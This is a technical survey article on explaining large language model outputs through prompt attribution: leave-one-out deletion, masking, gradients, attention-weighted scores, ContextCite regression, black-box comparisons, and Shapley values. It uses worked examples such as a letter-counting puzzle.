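# Prompt attribution and in-context exemplars as ways of explaining large language models

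## What counts as explaining an output by its prompt

Prompt attribution methods explain a large language model's output by scoring how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, documents, worked examples and the question. A part can be a word, a sentence, a whole document or a worked example, depending on what one wants to know.

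Worked examples, also called exemplars, demonstrations or few-shot examples, are especially important in this work because a model can pick up a task from them. An explanation may trace an answer back to one exemplar. Researchers also alter exemplars to see what the model took from them, and use exemplars to show a model what a good explanation looks like. Many of these methods need only the input text and the output probabilities. How much they reveal about the computation in between is harder to determine and depends on a few definitions.

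### From prompt to probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" lower probabilities. To write text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

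The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. A response therefore never comes from the prompt alone. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model draws on its weights to answer "Darwin".

A prompt can also teach, though. The following puzzle comes, slightly adapted, from a test that Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, designed to find out whether attribution methods can pick out a decisive exemplar:

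```
aa → aaaa
hh → hhhh
vvv → vvvvv
i → ?
```

The lines for aa and hh fit both "double the letters" and "add two letters". The line for vvv fits only "add two letters", since doubling would give six letters, so the answer is iii rather than ii. A model that gets this right has worked out the rule from the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, where performance improves while the weights stay fixed and only the context and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes) change.

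The weights still affect the answer. When Ye and colleagues removed the deciding exemplar from puzzles like this one, the small model Gemma-2-2B favoured doubling about two times in three. Nothing in the remaining text favours doubling over adding, so the preference must come from the weights.

Attribution methods usually start from a response that the model has already given and measure how probable that same response would be under a changed prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, take the probability of a whole response to be the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt P and a response R made of tokens r₁ to rₙ:

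p(R | P) = p(r₁ | P) × p(r₂ | P, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | P, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model writes one letter per token and ends its answer with a line break. Using invented numbers, say it assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 to the three i's in order and 0.95 to the line break, so iii has a probability of about 0.81. The answer ii shares the first two factors, but its line break comes one step earlier. If the model assigns that line break a probability of 0.08, ii has a probability of about 0.076.

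Products like these shrink quickly. A hundred token probabilities of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a token is zero if the model gives it a probability of 1 and negative otherwise. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, iii scores −0.21 and ii scores −2.58. The gap of 2.37 nats means that iii is about eleven times as probable as ii. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, call this kind of gap the margin and judge each experiment by how far it shifts the margin.

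Almost all of the gap in the puzzle arises at the third position, where the model either writes another letter or stops. In a longer response, a score for the whole text could hide a decisive token like that one among dozens of routine ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also define scores for a chosen stretch of the response, given everything the model wrote before it. As *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, running the model once over a prompt and a finished response yields the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so testing an altered prompt takes only one run.

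### One puzzle, four questions

Someone who asks why the model answered iii could have any of four questions in mind.

Someone asking for an explanation may want to know which part of the prompt influenced the answer. Prompt attribution addresses this, most directly by deleting or altering a part and measuring the change in the answer's probability. The survey *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes other methods: computing how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's internal representation, fitting a simpler model to the results of many altered prompts, or dividing the output's score back through the network layer by layer. In the puzzle, the last line might well get the highest score, since without the i there is nothing to answer. That result would be correct but useless to anyone curious about the rule.

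Someone curious about the rule wants to know which exemplar settled it. The vvv line did, but only together with at least one other line, because alone it also fits "always write five letters". One way to find such an exemplar is to score whole exemplars instead of single tokens, a method Ye and colleagues tested. Another is to edit the exemplars and see whether the output changes. If the line read vvv → vvvvvv, a model that relied on it should switch its answer to ii.

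The simplest approach is to ask the model which rule it used. This self-explanation has the advantage of being in words, whereas attribution gives only numbers. But the reply is more output from the same next-token process, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the earlier answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the network, the researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

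Finding those paths meant answering the further question of which internal steps produced the output. Researchers study this by changing the activations of particular components and observing how the output changes. If a set of components carries out a computation together, they call it a circuit, and Gao and Gao traced one that labels sentences from exemplars. The work is slow and the results are partial. Anthropic estimated that its method took a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

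A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A model's report that it "adds two letters" might correctly describe what it does to its inputs even if no component inside it represents the number two.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to two meanings of "attribution" in research on language models. Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports a statement by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it or implying it. It depends only on the two texts, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

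Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused the model to produce a statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, where they compared the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because removing a sentence requires no retraining.

Corroborative and contributive methods give different results when a model misreads its prompt. Suppose a document in the prompt contains the sentence "The museum moved its coins to York in 2019 and its maps to Leeds in 2021", and the model answers that the coins are in Leeds. A corroborative method returns nothing, because nothing in the document supports this answer. A contributive method should return the sentence about the move, since the model would probably not have mentioned Leeds without it, and a reader can then see the mistake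 by checking that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to argue for contributive attribution.

Conversely, a sentence in the prompt can corroborate an answer without causing it. If the prompt states that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, that sentence supports the answer "Darwin", but deleting it may change nothing because the model learned the fact in training. In that case, a good contributive method would not attribute the answer to any part of the prompt.

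There is also more than one way to measure contribution. Worledge and colleagues contrast a measure based on the probability of the original words with one based on their meaning. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model would say "at least 3,000 kilometers" without a source, that source contributed to the meaning of the answer. If it would say "3,475,000 meters", the source didn't affect the meaning, even though removing it may have made the original wording much less likely. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses the probability of the wording, so its scores can reflect changes in phrasing as well as content.

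### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words. When the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of the model's answer. Yet the highlights would not show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval of an explanation nor its usefulness is evidence that it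 is faithful. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation that loses some information about the model.

A deletion score for the vvv line can accurately describe how the answer depends on that line, and anyone with access to the model can check it by deleting the line again. The score can therefore be faithful to the model's input-output behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also match the model's internal mechanisms. A deletion score doesn't meet this standard because it contains no information about mechanisms.

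### Same answers, different procedures

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that many tests of faithfulness rest on the seldom-stated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is false in general, which is the central difficulty in explaining a model by its prompt, because a correct account of how outputs depend on inputs can fit several different internal procedures.

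A list of sums with correct answers is compatible with three different procedures for addition. People carry the 1, while Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds each kind of remainder separately. For 6 + 8, it gets 0 for division by 2, 4 for division by 5 and 4 for division by 10, and the full set of remainders represents 14. The paper calls its account incomplete because confirming the mechanism required pushing the representations to many times their natural strength.

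The same is true of the letter puzzle. A network might count the letters in the query, add two and write that many letters. It might instead copy the query and repeat the last letter twice. Both procedures give iii, and both could depend equally on the vvv line, in which case every deletion score would be the same. A new query such as ab might separate them, since copying gives abbb while counting leaves it unclear which letters to write. But some procedures give the same output for every input, so testing more prompts can't distinguish them.

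He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built such a pair: a small network whose units feed back into each other and a chain with no feedback. At a fixed delay, the two had exactly the same relation between input and output. They proved that experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay could not show which network was which, however many were run. Recording a single unit inside gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

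They found a looser version of the problem in Pythia-160m, a small language model trained ten times with only the random starting point changed. All ten runs completed sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name 91 to 99% of the time. They then looked for the smallest set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that could carry the answer. A set qualified if replacing its outputs with those from a different prompt switched the model to a different name more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five. The runs did not behave identically, so well-chosen prompts might distinguish a few of them, but their accuracy did not indicate how many heads each one needed.

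Looking inside a network narrows the choice of procedures but doesn't always reduce it to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the units in each one had several valid interpretations. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by checking whether interventions on the network had the effects that each algorithm predicts, and both algorithms got a perfect score.

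## Scoring one part of the prompt at a time

The most direct way to measure how much a part of the prompt contributed to a response is to delete it and see how much less probable the response becomes. This is leave-one-out attribution. For a prompt P and a response R, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of part i as:

score(i) = log p(R | P) − log p(R | P without i)

To compute the score for part i, a program first runs the model over the full prompt and the response and sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It then deletes part i, runs the model over the shortened prompt followed by the same response, and sums the log-probabilities again. The model generates no new text in the second run. The program takes the difference between the two sums, puts part i back, and moves on to the next part.

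In the letter puzzle, the answer iii had a probability of 0.81, or −0.21 nats. If deleting the vvv line lowers this to 0.30, or −1.20 nats, the line scores 0.99 nats, meaning it made the answer 2.7 times as probable. If deleting the hh line only lowers the probability to 0.78, that line scores 0.04. A negative score would mean the answer becomes more probable without the part. A score near zero, like the hh line's, is ambiguous because the line might be useless or the aa line might provide the same information.

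Some researchers subtract probabilities instead of their logarithms, which can change the ranking of parts. On the probability scale, a fall from 0.81 to 0.30 scores 0.51, while a fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 scores only 0.0001. With logarithms, the two scores are much closer, at 0.99 and 0.69 nats.

### What takes the place of the missing part

Deleting part of a prompt often damages the text that remains. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) discuss a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in "Palm Coast, FL", in which the model has to complete a sentence about his personal interests. Deleting the token "Palm" leaves "Coast, FL", which is not a city in Florida. If the model's prediction changes, the cause could be the lost information or the odd sentence. Replacing the token with filler causes the same problem. Miglani and colleagues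 warn that a model's outputs may be unreliable on inputs unlike natural text.

Their software library, Captum, therefore lets users swap a part for a natural alternative, such as Seattle for Palm Coast. Users can also group parts that need to change together, such as the name and the pronoun, so that "Sarah" doesn't end up with "His". The sentence stays natural, but the score now measures only the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle. If the model predicts golf for residents of both cities, the city scores near zero, even though removing all mention of where Dave lives might have changed the prediction. Captum can average over many replacements to make the score depend less on any one of them.

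Another option, masking, leaves the text unchanged but blocks the model from reading part of it. When a model processes a token, each attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of information from those positions. Masking sets the chosen token's weight to zero in every head and layer, and rescales the other weights so that they again add up to 1. Ye and colleagues removed tokens in this way. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result is exactly what the model would compute if the token were deleted and the others kept their position numbers. Ordinary deletion changes the position numbers of all later tokens. Masking avoids this, but it leaves a gap in the numbering that ordinary text never has, and the remaining words can be just as ungrammatical.

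Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position filled but treat the token there as unknown. They compare the response's probability under the real prompt with its average probability over every token v in the vocabulary that could stand at position i:

score(i) = log p(R | P) − log Σᵥ B(v) × p(R | P with v at position i)

The weight B(v) is the probability of v given the rest of the prompt on both sides. For "Palm" in the sentence about Dave, "Gold" might get a moderate weight and "seventeen" almost none, so implausible sentences hardly count. Language models only predict forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues obtain B(v) with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of v given the text before it by the probability of the text after it given v and the text before, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

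One of their cases shows how such a score can help with a faulty prompt. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was given a passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked for the probe's launch date. Its response was garbled but contained the right year. The token "age", the second half of the label, had a negative score, and the model's top replacement for it was "entence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", or even to the non-word "Passentence", the model answered "The answer is 1997." The score helped locate a sensitive token, but it couldn't be used to predict the improvement, because a negative score means that typical replacements make the original response more probable, and here the original response was the garbled one.

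The calculation takes a lot of compute because it requires a run for every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt needs 1.6 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They could compare it with five other methods on six of the models, and in most cases it did better than the others or nearly as well.

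### Support for one answer over another

The query line of the letter puzzle gets a high leave-one-out score that gives no information about the rule. Contrastive scoring removes this effect by measuring how much a part supports the response over a named alternative, the foil. Ye and colleagues use the answer that the wrong rule would give as the foil, which is ii in the puzzle. A part's contrastive score is then its score for iii minus its score for ii.

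Suppose that deleting the query line divides the probabilities of both iii and ii by 100. The line's ordinary score is 4.6 nats, but its contrastive score is zero. Now suppose that deleting the vvv line lowers the probability of iii from 0.81 to 0.30 and raises that of ii from 0.076 to 0.65. The ordinary score of 0.99 understates how much the line matters to the choice between the rules. The contrastive score is 3.14, because the line both raised the probability of the right answer and lowered that of the wrong one.

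Ye and colleagues adopted contrastive scores because Yin and Neubig had found in 2022 that they did better than ordinary scores in quantitative tests. However, contrastive scores require a foil, and a long summary has no obvious one. Different foils also give different explanations. If a model answers "Darwin" to the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the foil "Wallace" would highlight the parts of the prompt that favour one naturalist over another, while the foil "Charles" would highlight the parts that favour answering with a surname.

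### Reducing the number of runs

Leave-one-out attribution takes one run for the full prompt and one for each part, so scoring each sentence of a thousand-sentence document takes 1,001 runs. Liu and colleagues note that this can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the response. Their system, AttriBoT, combines several shortcuts.

The first loses no accuracy. A language model's computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so when a program deletes sentence 40, the model's results for sentences 1 to 39 remain valid. Storing and reusing them saves about half the computation.

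AttriBoT can also score large units before small ones. For example, if a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, the program deletes each paragraph in turn and keeps the two with the highest scores. It then deletes each of their 20 sentences in turn from a document cut down to those two paragraphs. This takes ten long runs and 20 runs that are a fifth as long, which is about as much work as 14 long runs instead of 100. The shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The shortcut could still fail if two paragraphs contain the same decisive fact, because deleting either one changes little and the program may discard both.

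Using a smaller model of the same family as a proxy reduces computation the most. The large model writes the response, and the program measures how the small model's probability for that response changes with each deletion. Replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 8 billion cuts the computation per run by a factor of almost nine. To limit the loss of accuracy, the program can use the proxy only to discard unimportant parts, then score the rest with the large model. In the HotpotQA examples, proxies that discarded half of the sources kept 90% of the important ones.

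Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The combined shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster, so it took a thirtieth of the time the model had spent writing the response. The scores also matched exact leave-one-out scores more closely than earlier methods' scores did. But proxy scores measure how the small model depends on the prompt. If the large model learned a fact in training but the small one has to read it in the prompt, the proxy score for the sentence stating that fact will be too high.

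### Gradients

Gradient methods score all parts of the prompt at once, without deleting any of them. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every token in the prompt. This requires access to the weights, and the backward pass takes considerable extra memory.

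Ye and colleagues tested three scores of this kind. In the table, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, X is the whole prompt, and gᵢ is the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to xᵢ. The last column shows the result of applying each formula to f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ at x = 5.

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | sum of the absolute values of the entries of gᵢ | 0.007 |
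| Input times gradient | gᵢ · xᵢ | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(X′ + α(X − X′)) dα | 0.993 |

The function in the example rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out just below 1. At x = 5 its value is 0.993 and its slope is only 0.007, so a small change in x does almost nothing, although setting x to zero would reduce the output to 0. Such a function is saturated, and a language model can be in a similar state when it is nearly certain of its answer. The first two scores use only the slope at the actual input, so they miss almost the entire effect of x.

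Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from a baseline input X′ to the actual input. In the example, the baseline is 0, the input is 5, and the average slope between them is about 0.199. Multiplying this by the distance of 5 gives 0.993, which equals f(5) − f(0). With a single variable, integrated gradients always equal the effect of resetting it to the baseline. With many tokens, only the sum of the scores has to equal the effect of resetting the whole prompt, and one token's score can differ from the effect of deleting it.

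A program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, each of which needs its own forward and backward run. The result also depends on the baseline, which for text is usually not a real input. Ye and colleagues followed common practice and used a baseline of zeros, which corresponds to no token in the vocabulary, and the points between the baseline and the prompt don't correspond to any text either. Integrated gradients therefore avoid the saturation problem but take the model further from natural inputs than most deletions do. In Ye and colleagues' tests with exemplars, the simple gradient norm often did better than integrated gradients.

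### Estimating all deletions at once

Liaw and colleagues combine the speed of gradients with an estimate of what the gradient misses. They give each token a weight that controls how strongly attention masks it, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function of the n weights and can be written as a Taylor series, a sum of terms of increasing order. The first-order coefficients are the gradient, which one forward and backward pass computes for all tokens. The second-order terms include a coefficient for every pair of tokens, and the third-order terms include one for every triple, which is far too many to compute separately.

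Leave-one-out scores need only a few of these coefficients. Suppose that only second-order terms remain, with a coefficient Aᵢⱼ for tokens i and j. Deleting token i changes one weight and leaves the others at zero, so its effect is Aᵢᵢ. To estimate Aᵢᵢ for all tokens together, pick a random direction in which each token j gets a number gⱼ that is either +1 or −1. A single calculation of how the gradient changes in that direction gives, for every i, a multiple of

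Aᵢ₁g₁ + Aᵢ₂g₂ + … + Aᵢₙgₙ

Multiplying this sum by gᵢ turns the term with j = i into Aᵢᵢ, since gᵢ² is 1. Every other term is as likely to be positive as negative, so these terms tend to cancel when averaged over several random directions. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers in place of +1 and −1, which makes the same idea work for higher orders. They call each calculation a sketch. For the few tokens whose estimates vary most, their algorithm measures the effect of deletion directly.

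They proved that the number of model evaluations required to estimate all n scores with an error proportional to ε grows no faster than

√log(1/ε) / ε

There is a 99% probability that all the estimates meet this accuracy. The formula does not include the length of the prompt, so doubling the prompt does not increase the number of evaluations, although each one then covers a longer text. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about twelve times as many evaluations.

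The formula leaves out a constant factor, which is large in the proof. For an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the proof's settings require more than 110,000 evaluations, so the method is guaranteed to need fewer evaluations than direct deletion only for prompts with more parts than that. Fewer evaluations may be enough in practice. A sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it computes derivatives of several orders.

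The theorem assumes that the model is stable, meaning that the response's log-probability changes smoothly as tokens fade out and the total size of the Taylor coefficients shrinks rapidly from one order to the next. The limit on this total must also stay the same for longer prompts, so only a limited number of tokens can have large effects. A response that depended strongly on thousands of separate details in a document would violate this assumption.

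Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. Even for stable functions, no algorithm that relies on evaluations of this kind can guarantee the same accuracy with substantially fewer of them. The bound applies to methods that treat the model as a black box, so a method that used the network's structure might need fewer evaluations.

In a small experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short news items and asked what colour a new ceramic coating turns when heated, which only the seventh item mentioned. As expected, deleting that item reduced the log-probability of the answer most. They measured that item's effect directly and sketched the other eleven, using eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method.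 The researchers call these experiments "extremely minimal" and point out that deleting each of the twelve items in turn might have been faster. It is still unknown whether large models are stable on long prompts, where the method would save the most time.

### Attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores because the model already computes them, and each one measures how much a head draws on a particular token. The simplest method averages the weights that all heads give to a part of the prompt while the model generates the response.

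Researchers argued about this use of attention in 2019. As Shilpika and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention's value as an explanation depends on how one defines and tests explanations. The ContextCite paper later tested attention against the effects of deletion and found it accurate for some language models and very inaccurate for others.

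One reason is that attention heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows this with an example in which Phi-3.5-mini is given a football report and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. While the model was listing the distances of the three field goals, one head in layer 19 attended mostly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the report, but heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention weights over all heads mixes the useful weights with the others.

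Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score(i) = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the attention from head h to part i, summed over the tokens in the part and averaged over the tokens in the response. The coefficient θₕ is the same for all prompts. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random groups of parts from each training example and record the probability of the original response. They then adjust the coefficients until the scores predict these probabilities as well as possible. After that, scoring a new prompt requires no deletions.

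AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every prompt, and it was several times more efficient. Using it to remove unimportant text from HotpotQA prompts improved the models' answers. These results don't settle the old dispute in favour of attention, because the coefficients come from deletion experiments. A high coefficient shows that a head's attention helps predict which deletions matter, but the head might not carry the information the model uses.

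*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, where the parts are regions of the image. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads provides 1,152 attention values for each region and stretch of text, with almost no extra computation. The predictor was trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable for mistakes, which are often what people want to explain.

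### Models that give no probabilities

Companies that offer models over the internet often withhold attention weights and gradients, and some return no probabilities or only a few. One can still change the prompt, let the model write a new response and compare the two texts. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, mask one token at a time and measure the difference in either of two ways. The first converts both responses into embeddings that represent their meaning and subtracts the similarity of the embeddings from 1. The second subtracts the share of tokens in the new response that also occur in the old one:

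score(i) = 1 − (number of shared tokens) / (number of tokens in the new response)

Both scores are coarser than a change in probability. If masking a token lowers the probability of "POSITIVE" from 0.99 to 0.55, a model that always picks the most probable token still writes "POSITIVE", and the score is zero. If the model picks tokens at random, two responses can differ even when the prompt hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues limited this variation by setting the randomness to its minimum.

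The scores were tested on prompts that asked for the sentiment of a sentence. GPT-3.5's label changed in 70% of cases when random words replaced those with the highest meaning-based scores, and in 8% when they replaced the lowest-scoring words. For Llama-2, the figures were 68% and 29%. Scores based on token overlap separated the words less well: the figures were 55% and 5% for GPT-3.5, and 53% and 38% for Llama-2.

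Dong and colleagues also tried a score based on log-probabilities, which did slightly worse than comparing meanings. This is weak evidence against leave-one-out, because their version didn't keep the response fixed. It looked up the original tokens' probabilities while the model wrote a new response, so once the two responses diverged, the probabilities came from different contexts. GPT-3.5's interface also returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. For any other token, their formula uses a log-probability of zero, which means the token is certain, so the score could miss the largest effects.

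Regenerating the response after every deletion requires a new model run each time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a substitute scorer on text that the model has already written. The scorer gives each pair of prompt and response a number called energy. Training lowers the energy of genuine pairs and raises it for mismatched ones, such as part of a prompt combined with part of the response to a different prompt. A second, smaller network then learns to select prompt sentences. Its training rewards selections that have low energy when paired with the response sentence being explained, and that leave the remaining prompt sentences with high energy.

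Collecting the training data for the substitute scorer took 20,000 queries, but explaining a prompt with it takes none. The researchers compared it with a version of LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions and used 1,000 queries per prompt. The substitute scorer therefore uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

To test the selected sentences, Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. The models then wrote each biography again, once from only the selected facts and once from only the others, and the researchers checked how far each new text implied the original sentence. A good selection gives a large gap between the two results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.108 for the substitute scorer, 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for a random selection. When the researchers measured sentence similarity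 instead, the gap was 0.023 for the substitute scorer and 0.301 for LIME. Matching words between the facts and the biography gave a gap of 0.240, although the similarity measure favours methods that look for shared wording.

Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. The scorer mainly learns which prompt and response sentences tend to occur together, so its selections may be closer to corroborative than contributive attribution. For example, it could select a sentence about Darwin's authorship even if the model would have given the same response without it.

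## Scoring combinations of prompt parts

Leave-one-out attribution can miss a fact that appears more than once. If two sentences in a prompt give the same date, both get a score near zero, even if the model could not have given the date without at least one of them. Detecting this requires deleting more than one part at a time. A prompt of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, 152,096 triples and about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets in all, so a method can test only some deletions and has to make assumptions about the rest.

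### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes about half of the prompt at once. For each run, the program tosses a fair coin for every sentence to decide whether it stays, then measures the probability p of the original response given what remains. It converts p to a logit:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 0.5 is 0, that of 0.9 is about 2.2 and that of 0.1 is about −2.2. Logits can take any value, as a sum of scores can, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. A long response has a tiny probability, so its logit is almost the same as its log-probability.

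After a number of runs, the program fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the logit from the sentences present:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The weights wᵢ are the attribution scores. A weight of 2 means the sentence adds 2 to the logit, whatever else is in the prompt.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses the lasso, a form of regression that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|. The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable if the response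 depends on only a few sentences.

When only one sentence matters, the response is probable in the runs that include it and improbable in the others. Each sentence is randomly included or left out of each run, so 32 runs can be enough to identify the relevant one: the chance that a given irrelevant sentence has the same pattern is about one in four billion. When several sentences matter, their patterns overlap, and separating them takes more runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result that the number of runs only has to grow in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of relevant sentences and n the total. Going from 98 sentences to 980 therefore takes about one and a half times as many runs, but doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles the number of runs.

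Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted how many sentences usually matter, treating a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement in the response by a factor of two or more. The number was usually small in both news summaries and question answering. But they deleted the sentences one at a time, so the count would miss a fact that appears twice.

The surrogate also assumes that the effects of removing sentences add up. This held in the Antarctica example, where two sentences accounted for most of the response and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. The researchers expect the formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information. Liaw and colleagues likewise point out that surrogates have no accuracy guarantee when parts interact. Their own guarantee is for leave-one-out scores. If two sentences gave the same date,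 both scores would be accurate but zero, because removing either sentence would leave the date in the prompt.

### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much less probable the response becomes without the k parts that have the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(R | P) − log p(R | P without the k highest-scoring parts)

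A bigger drop means the method found parts that matter more. For k = 1, no method can produce a bigger drop than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out tests the deletion of each part.

The linear datamodeling score tests how well a method predicts the effects of deleting random combinations of prompt parts. Researchers make new random deletions and, for each one, add up the scores of the parts that remain. They then rank the deletions by this sum and by the actual probability of the response, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the scores are useless. Because it compares only the order, a method can do well even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

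In 2024, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norms and similarity of meaning on both measures. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA (which pairs each question with a whole Wikipedia article) and a set of news articles to summarise. Using 64 to 256 deletions improved the scores further. ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when the parts were single words rather than sentences. The researchers suggest this is because a response depends on more words than sentences, and because words depend more on one another.

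### Shapley values

The best-known way to share credit among parts that work together is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for players in a cooperative game. The method starts with none of the prompt's parts, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each part with the resulting change in the response's probability. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The values always add up to the difference in the response's probability between the full prompt and the prompt with none of the parts.

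Suppose a model is asked when a rocket took off and answers 4 May. The answer has a probability of 0.9 with two relevant sentences in the prompt and 0.1 with neither. The sentences might be "The launch was on 4 May" and "The rocket lifted off on 4 May", in which case either is enough. Or they might be "The launch came two days after the test" and "The test was on 2 May", in which case the model needs both.

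| | Either is enough ("or") | Both are necessary ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither sentence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
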